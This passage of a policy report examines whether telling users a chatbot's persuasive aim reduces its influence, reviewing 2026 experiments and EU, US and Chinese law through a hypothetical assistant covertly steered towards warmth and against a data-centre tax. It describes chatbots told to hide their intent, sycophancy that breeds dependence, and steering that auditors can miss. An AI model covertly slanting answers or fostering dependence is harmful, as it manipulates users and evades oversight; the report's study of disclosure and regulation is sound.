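This can't be the whole explanation, because a label can fail even when it is informative. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written message about a policy. The share who thought an AI had written it was only 31% without a label and 95% with one, yet the two groups' opinions moved by almost exactly the same amount. The label credited an "expert AI model", which may have made the message seem more authoritative. Knowing that an AI wrote an argument also gives readers little reason to doubt it, unless they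 know that somebody wanted the AI to argue that side.

### Persuasion knowledge

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the effect of the intent notice with the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. According to this model, people learn over their lives how advertisers, salespeople and campaigners try to influence them. When they recognise such an attempt, they question why the speaker chose these facts and left out others. A notice can prompt this questioning only if it tells people something new about the speaker's intent.

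The other measures fit this account. Compared with the label group, people who saw the intent notice scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale for awareness of the persuasion attempt. They also rated the chatbot 0.62 points more manipulative and reported 0.49 points more counter-arguing (looking for flaws and thinking of opposing evidence). About twice as many openly disagreed in the chat. They wrote slightly more messages than the control group rather than ending the conversation early. Anger stayed low in every group, which suggests that people resisted because they thought harder, rather than because they resented being pushed.

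The order of events is less certain, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counter-arguing after people had given their final opinion. Some who hadn't changed their minds may have assumed they had argued back. Others may have reported a smaller change because they didn't want to look easily led.

Even without a notice, participants scored about 4.6 out of 7 for awareness, probably in part because they had read in the survey that the chatbot represented a campaign. Users of an everyday assistant get no such hint, so they could learn more from an intent notice than the participants did.

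### The half that remained

People who were told the chatbot's aim still moved 6.3 points towards its position, partly because only 79% of them remembered the notice. If the notice affected only those who remembered it, which is close to what the researchers' calculation assumes, it reduced their shift by 8.6 points. They would still have moved 4 or 5 points.

The chatbot's arguments may also have been good. An automated check rated 95.7% of 12,681 factual claims as accurate. People who know a speaker is partisan can still reasonably change their minds when they hear a relevant fact. The accuracy rating also means that the notice weakened persuasion that relied mostly on accurate information.

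*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows this drawback more directly. In the study, ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the model leaned against their party. The strongest version of this warning reduced the correction's effect by 28%, and those who read it wrote and argued more. Anyone who wants to discredit an accurate chatbot could use the same kind of warning.

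The intent notice also affected views of the campaign. People found its methods less acceptable by 0.34 points out of seven, and their support for penalties against it rose by 0.35. The changes are modest, but they give a deployer another reason, besides losing half its influence, not to volunteer such a notice.

### How far the result extends

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model with one set of instructions, on issues they chose because chatbots had already shifted people's views on them. The choice of issues is probably the least important of these limits, since the notice reduced persuasion by 7.6 points on the more persuadable half of the issues and 6.2 points on the other half. Disclosure might affect persuasion differently when a chatbot relies on emotion or flattery rather than facts.

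The notice also disclosed the aim, the method and the order to conceal the aim all together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Learning about the concealment may account for much of the overall effect. Each person saw the notice once, during a paid study that required at least two rounds of conversation. People who saw it every day might stop reading it. But in a real campaign, some might leave as soon as they saw it, which would protect them completely.

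The approach also depends on the deployer being honest. The researchers knew the chatbot's true instructions because they had set them. A company that wanted to influence its users covertly could publish a harmless aim or no aim at all, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### A general warning about AI persuasion

A warning that applies to all chatbots needs no cooperation from the deployer. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their political views, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

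This short lesson cut the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%), about the same share as the intent notice. In absolute terms, the average reduction was 2.1 points, compared with 6.8 in the UK experiment, because the chatbots in these experiments generally changed people's views less. General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not significant.

The second experiment also tested a more specific warning, which named the side the chatbot would argue for. This warning reduced the change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning. Both estimates have margins of more than three points either way, so naming the side could still help somewhat. But the result suggests that people may not need to know a chatbot's detailed instructions to resist it, as long as they suspect it has an aim.

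DiGiuseppe and Robison had less success with a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts. It weakened persuasion significantly less than their warnings about bias against the reader's party. Orchinik and Rand's warning may have worked better because it describes a motive rather than a flaw, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict.

### Where warnings failed

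Warnings about intent don't always work, as *Just the Facts* found for conspiracy beliefs. Orchinik and Rand caution that their own result may not extend from political attitudes to factual beliefs.

Shopping is another exception. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people used a chatbot to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the books were sponsored. When the chatbot promoted sponsored books without disclosure, 61.2% of people chose one. With a warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% did, a difference that chance could explain. The true reduction could be as large as perhaps 12 points, but halving the chatbot's effect would have required a reduction of about 20. Shoppers may not mind that a seller is promoting a book if the book appeals to them.

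A deployer can also tell a chatbot to hide its intent instead of disclosing it. When Salvi and colleagues did this, the chatbot persuaded fewer people, but 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, about twice the share expected by chance. People's average accuracy at spotting the promotion was 9.5%, where 100% means naming only sponsored products.

Warnings failed most clearly where people had no argument to resist. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), people wrote short essays with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Their views moved towards that side, and warning them about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that views also shifted among the roughly 30% of people in one experiment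 who accepted none of the tool's suggestions.

### A notice for a steered model

The intent notice could quote the chatbot's instructions because they existed as text. With a steered chatbot, the deployer could publish only a list of several thousand numbers, and a trained trait has no single location in the weights. Neither the numbers nor the weights would show why the deployer wanted the trait, so the deployer would have to explain its aim in its own words, for example that it had made the chatbot warmer so that people would use it more. Orchinik and Rand's result is encouraging because their warning worked without quoting any instructions.

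A steering vector is better at changing a chatbot's manner than at making an argument, and it's hard for users to argue against a warm manner. The closest evidence comes from *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that hidden instructions had made sycophantic. Some saw a banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner lowered their trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but it did not reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. A plain AI label changed none of these outcomes.

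Disclosing a trait might therefore reduce dependence more than it reduces distorted beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, and the banner did not change that feeling. The banner also described the chatbot's behaviour without mentioning anyone's motive for it. No one appears to have tested a notice that a company made its chatbot agreeable to keep users coming back.

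Even perfectly rational users might be misled by a sycophantic chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models users who know that a chatbot may be sycophantic and estimate how sycophantic it is from its replies. They still sometimes become convinced of something false, though much less often than users who suspect nothing. In the model, users quickly detect an extremely sycophantic chatbot and start to doubt it, so a deployer trying to shape their beliefs would do better with a milder one.

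Notices during the conversation might help more than a general warning at the start. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat window that tags manipulative replies, highlights the relevant phrase and explains the hidden aim it may serve. Among 488 people seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful aim, those who saw these notices shifted 78% less towards that aim.

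The tags were reliable because the researchers had the chatbot write down its tactic before each reply, and the window took its tags from that plan. When two researchers tried to identify tactics from the replies alone, they agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. A steering vector can slant replies without a written plan, so a similar tool for a steered chatbot would have to detect the slant from the replies or the model's activations.

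## What deployers must disclose, and what they should

Stating a chatbot's aim roughly halved its influence in the 2026 experiment, but a company that wants to influence its users covertly has no reason to disclose that aim. To see how far the law would require disclosure, suppose a company offers a general assistant in Europe, the United States and China, and adds two steering vectors without telling anyone. One makes the assistant warmer, because tests showed that warm replies bring people back. The other tilts its answers against a proposed tax on data centres that the company would have to pay. The assistant mentions the tax's costs first and its benefits briefly, though every fact it gives is accurate.

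### The EU ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the main ban has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
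3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The company clearly puts a system into service, but whether it uses a banned technique is debatable. Users consciously read every word of the answers, so the slant hardly resembles the Commission's main examples of subliminal techniques, such as images flashed too fast to notice. The answers also contain nothing false, although EU courts have held that accurate information can mislead consumers if its presentation distorts their choices. The term "purposefully manipulative" fits best, because the Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion partly by whether the system's objectives are explained,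 and this company hid them.

Material distortion is harder to show, because the Commission requires a substantial impact, and covert argument barely changed opinions in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. An authority could rely on the company's objective instead of the effect, but it would need evidence that the company meant to impair people's ability to decide, not just to persuade them.

The case against the tax slant probably fails for lack of harm. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, and says the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. Somebody who becomes slightly less supportive of a tax has suffered none of these harms. The number of people affected matters when an authority judges how serious a harm is, but a million insignificant effects probably do not add up to a significant one.

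The warmth vector comes closer to falling under the ban. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. In the UK trial, warmer versions increased attachment without changing average emotional health, so an authority would have to show that serious harm to some users was likely. A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. That list does not include loneliness, though the Commission says the main ban may cover the exploitation of other weaknesses.

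Neither ban requires intent. The Commission mentions systems that learn manipulation because training on human feedback rewards it, which resembles what happened to GPT-4o. Companies may study manipulative techniques in the laboratory, but the research exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. An A/B test on ordinary users would probably be banned if it met the other criteria.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, and a year after the bans took effect no authority had announced enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and added prohibited practices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Digital Policy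 Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* reports that the additions that apply from 2 December concern "nudification" apps and child sexual abuse material, so they do not cover persuasion.

### A notice about the machine, not its aim

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The Digital Omnibus did not change the substance of this duty, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name, so the company in the example is a provider. It would still be one if it had adapted someone else's system, because under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that modifies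 an existing system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new one.

In the notice, the company must disclose that the system is artificial, not human. It need not disclose its aims, so it could comply fully while keeping both vectors secret. Under the guidelines, a line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a generic word like "assistant". The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission limits it to cases where there is almost no doubt. The company would therefore have to disclose that the system is an AI, even though nearly everyone in the 2026 experiment had worked that out unaided.

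The warmth vector might add to the company's duties. One notice is usually enough, but the Commission says periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where people may form emotional attachments or dependencies. These reminders would repeat that the assistant is an AI but would not explain why it is so friendly.

AI agents must also disclose the person they act for. This is the closest the guidelines come to requiring disclosure of whose interests a system serves. The rule was probably written for people who deal with someone else's agent, such as a hotel clerk taking a booking from one. An assistant that answers a tax question would presumably count as acting for the user, which is the impression the company wants to give.

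Another part of Article 50 requires deployers to tell people about emotion recognition, but the Act defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A company that used a probe to find lonely users from what they typed would not have to tell them under this rule.

Breaches of the transparency duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The guidelines themselves are not binding. The European Commission left their formal adoption until all the translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July.

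A chatbot that complies with Article 50 can still break other laws. EU consumer law prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics, and authorities need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy. This law could apply to a company that sold subscriptions to an "impartial" assistant, but it would be little help to someone who used the assistant for free and changed their mind about the tax.

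### What the largest developers file

The AI Act places further duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires them always to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

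Developers that sign the code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), file a report on each such model with the EU's AI Office before release. The report includes the training method, the system prompt, the principles the model is meant to follow and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. Developers may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it, but they publish at most a summary, from which they may remove sensitive commercial information.

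The signatories also promise to update the report when a model's "propensities" change materially, for example through more post-training. If the change is deliberate, they have to finish the update before releasing the changed model. Each update comes with a changelog that gives the date and explains how and why the report changed.

If the company in the example had signed the code, these promises would come closer than Article 50 to exposing the slant. But the code does not mention steering vectors, and the company could argue that a slight slant on one tax was not material. The code also doesn't bind a firm that steers a small open model. Still, if a company filed a principle of treating policy questions even-handedly and then added the tax vector, the AI Office would have a dated statement that the company's engineers could contradict.

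### Political advertising without an advertiser

The EU's regulation on political advertising, 2024/900, is the closest existing model for disclosing an aim. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Publishers must label political advertisements, name the sponsor, and link to a notice that states the amount spent and the source of the money.

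PPC Land's *European Commission releases implementation guidance for political advertising rules* quotes the regulation's broad definition of political advertising, which covers messages "liable and designed to influence" an election, voting behaviour or a legislative process, sent "by any means". A chatbot's slanted answer about the data centre tax could conceivably qualify if the tax is before a parliament. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who want to borrow the regulation's approach, say the regulation does not govern AI chatbots.

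Even on the broad reading, the company would probably not have to show its users a label. The European Union (2024) explains in the recitals, which give the regulation's reasons, that the transparency rules apply only to services normally provided for payment. In-house activity matters only for the chapter on targeting. A company that promotes its own interests through its own chatbot has no outside sponsor to name. If a trade association paid it to add the same vector, a label beside the answer might have to name the association.

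The recitals also make it hard to prove that a message was designed to influence people. The design must be evident from such things as the message's content, context and objective, and authorities can't infer it from the message's impact alone. A single answer that puts the costs of a tax first gives very little evidence of that design.

If the company used personal data to decide which users received the slant, it might need their explicit consent under the targeting chapter, which also forbids profiling people by their political opinions. These rules would not apply if the company steered everyone the same way.

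### Silence and neutrality in American law

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice of a product. Saying nothing at all about a subject is usually not deceptive. In its 1984 *International Harvester* decision, the commission distinguished such silence from half-truths, which can be deceptive.

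The company is therefore safest if it never describes its assistant's politics. If it advertises the assistant as neutral, the tax vector makes the advertisement misleading, as would a hidden prompt or a trained slant. Unfairness is a separate test, which requires substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The commission has said since 1980 that emotional harm doesn't ordinarily meet this test, so the warmth vector would be hard to challenge as unfair.

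The federal government sets stricter terms for the models it buys. Under Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, developers should not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put this into their contracts and to update their procedures by March 2026.

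The order comes close to imposing a duty based on purpose, and vendors can use disclosure to comply. It would cover the tax slant if an agency bought the assistant, but it doesn't protect the public, who may use the same model. Vendors can show compliance with system prompts, specifications and test results, none of which has to mention a steering vector, and the order discourages agencies from demanding weights. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so agencies may look harder for some slants than for others.

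California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Making a general assistant warmer could help bring it within the definition. The operator would then have to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. It would also have to remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People harmed when an operator breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

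An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid encouraging more use of the chatbot. Legislators removed that provision, the one most relevant to the warmth vector. As enacted, the law lets operators make a companion as affectionate as they want in order to keep adults talking.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

China has gone further on dependence. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, reports that five government bodies issued measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, citing emotional dependency and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the risks. The measures took effect on 15 July (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). The December 2025 draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce dependence. Because the draft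 rule concerns purpose, it would apply to the warmth vector, as it would if the company had used prompting or training instead.

China's final measures might not apply to this assistant. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) describes them as covering systems that simulate human personality in continuous emotional interactions with users. In a commentary on the draft, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) said much would depend on whether the rules reached virtually all chatbots or only companions.

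The measures offer little protection against political slant. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", so the government itself requires a slant on some subjects. The company would be in trouble if its answers on the tax departed from official policy, even if it disclosed the vector.

### Technique or purpose

Together, these laws would require the company to tell users that its assistant is an AI, which they already know, but in most cases wouldn't require it to disclose what it wants from them. A new disclosure duty could cover either the technique or its purpose and effect.

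Companies could easily avoid a rule that required them to disclose every steering vector, though the rule would be simple to state and an auditor with access to the running system could check it. A company can save a constant vector in the model file as a bias term, train the same trait into the weights, or get much of the effect with a hidden prompt. If legislators extended the rule to all these methods, it would cover every chatbot, because post-training gives every assistant its character. Users would then learn nothing from the notice, because it would appear on tutoring apps and propaganda alike.

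A rule based on effect doesn't require proof of intent. But a chatbot that accurately corrects a misconception also changes beliefs, and may change them more than a covert slant does. A slight slant is also hard to measure in any one person. The effect test in Article 5 handles serious injury reasonably well but would miss the tax vector completely.

People object more to the purpose of steering than to the technique. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards, it hardly mattered whether Anthropic had used vectors or prompts. But purpose is hard to judge because companies have mixed motives. A model's warmth can both please customers and keep lonely people online, and the company can say it intended only to please customers.

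A workable rule might therefore require a company to disclose any setting it chose or kept because of an effect on users' beliefs, choices or dependence that the users had not asked for. A company that makes its assistant less curt because customers complained would not have to disclose the change. A company that steers its model to prevent dangerous answers may still have to disclose this, but it can state its reason openly. The rule would also cover accidental sycophancy that a company knowingly keeps to retain users.

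### Finding the purpose in the records

Companies rarely write down an improper motive, but they do compare versions of a model before releasing one. Suppose the company in the example tested three versions and got these results (the figures are invented):

| Version | Users who found it helpful | Users who came back the next day | Users who opposed the tax afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vectors | 81% | 40% | 45% |
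| Warmth only | 81% | 43% | 45% |
| Warmth and tax slant | 80% | 43% | 46% |

If the company then releases the version with both vectors, its own figures undermine the innocent explanations. The slant made the assistant slightly less helpful, did not bring more users back, and benefited the company only by increasing opposition to the tax.

The choice of warmth over no vectors is harder to judge. More people came back even though they found the assistant no more helpful, which might be a sign of dependence. But they may also have enjoyed the conversations more, which would be a benefit.

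A company could avoid creating such evidence by not measuring opinions. But it would still need examples to build the vector, and an investigator who found a hundred passages against the tax and a hundred in its favour could easily tell what they were for. A disclosure law should therefore make companies keep the vectors, the examples, and the measures they used to choose between versions. The case for keeping records is stronger for steering than for a published prompt, because steering leaves no text in the conversation and engineers can turn it off before an inspector arrives.

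### Comparing the duties

| Duty | Who proposes or already uses it | What it would reveal about the tax slant |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users the aim | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The slant, if the company is truthful |
| Publish prompts and behaviour policies | xAI publishes Grok's prompts; Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution | Nothing, unless the company wrote the slant into them |
| Log each change and the reason for it | Signatories of the EU code, in reports to the AI Office | When the answers changed, and the official reason |
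| File vectors, examples and training targets | Signatories of the EU code file their prompts and a description of training, but not this much detail | The slant, and good evidence of its purpose |
| Ban covert manipulation | The EU, in Article 5; the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues for a right not to be manipulated | Nothing until someone finds it by other means |

The duties work best together, because prosecutors need records to enforce a ban, and someone must be able to check the notices given to users.

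Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would add the aim and instructions to the AI label that Article 50 already requires. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent by requiring online platforms to explain the main parameters that rank posts in a feed. The usual objection is notice fatigue. The Commission itself warns of "banner blindness", and few people would read a paragraph about the maker's interests if every chatbot opened with one. A better notice would appear only where the aim applies. For example, the company could put one sentence beside the assistant's answers on the tax, saying that it opposes the tax and has adjusted the assistant to reflect that. Warmth has no such obvious moment for a notice, so a short entry in the settings, with a switch to turn the vector off, might do more good than a banner.

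A company willing to steer people secretly may also be willing to lie about it, so notices aren't enough on their own, but they can still help. American law mostly lets companies stay silent but punishes false claims. If it required them to state the aim of their steering, a company that steers secretly would have to either reveal the slant or make a false statement that its staff could expose.

Free speech is a more serious objection, especially in the United States. A company can argue that its chatbot's answers are its own expression, like a newspaper's editorials. The EU's advertising regulation exempts opinions published under editorial responsibility unless a third party pays for them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated the way social media companies select and arrange posts as protected expression, at least for some feeds. The same year, a federal appeals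 court blocked part of a California law that required such companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation.

Courts would probably be more willing to uphold a duty to disclose facts than one that made companies judge their own politics. The law could require a company to disclose what it changed and what result it was aiming for, without requiring it to say whether the assistant is biased. A ban on political slant would be much harder to defend, because officials would have to decide which answers were neutral. Newspaper readers know when they are reading an editorial, and a disclosure duty would only put chatbot users in the same position.

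### Trade secrets and open weights

Companies can reasonably object to publishing their vectors and training examples, because competitors could copy them. The objection is much weaker against a confidential filing. Under the EU code, the AI Office already gets the full report and the public gets an edited one. For the most detailed material, the code requires companies to keep documentation for at least ten years and hand it over on request, so regulators don't have to collect thousands of vectors that nobody has time to examine. The aim of the steering is hardly a trade secret. A rival learns nothing useful from knowing that a company opposes a tax, and by disclosing it the company mainly loses influence over its users.

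Open-weight models raise a different problem, since anyone can download one, steer it and offer it to the public. Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 5 or Article 50 of the AI Act, but someone who releases only a model, as a component for others to build on, does not owe users the Article 50 notice. That duty falls on whoever turns the model into a service. This puts most of the responsibility in a sensible place, because a company that adds a steering vector knows what it added, which the publisher of the weights can't know in advance.

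Some operators will be anonymous, or abroad and out of regulators' reach, and will ignore any disclosure rule. Most of them will struggle to find an audience. The operators best placed to shift opinion on a large scale are companies whose assistants millions of people use daily, and regulators can identify and reach those companies.
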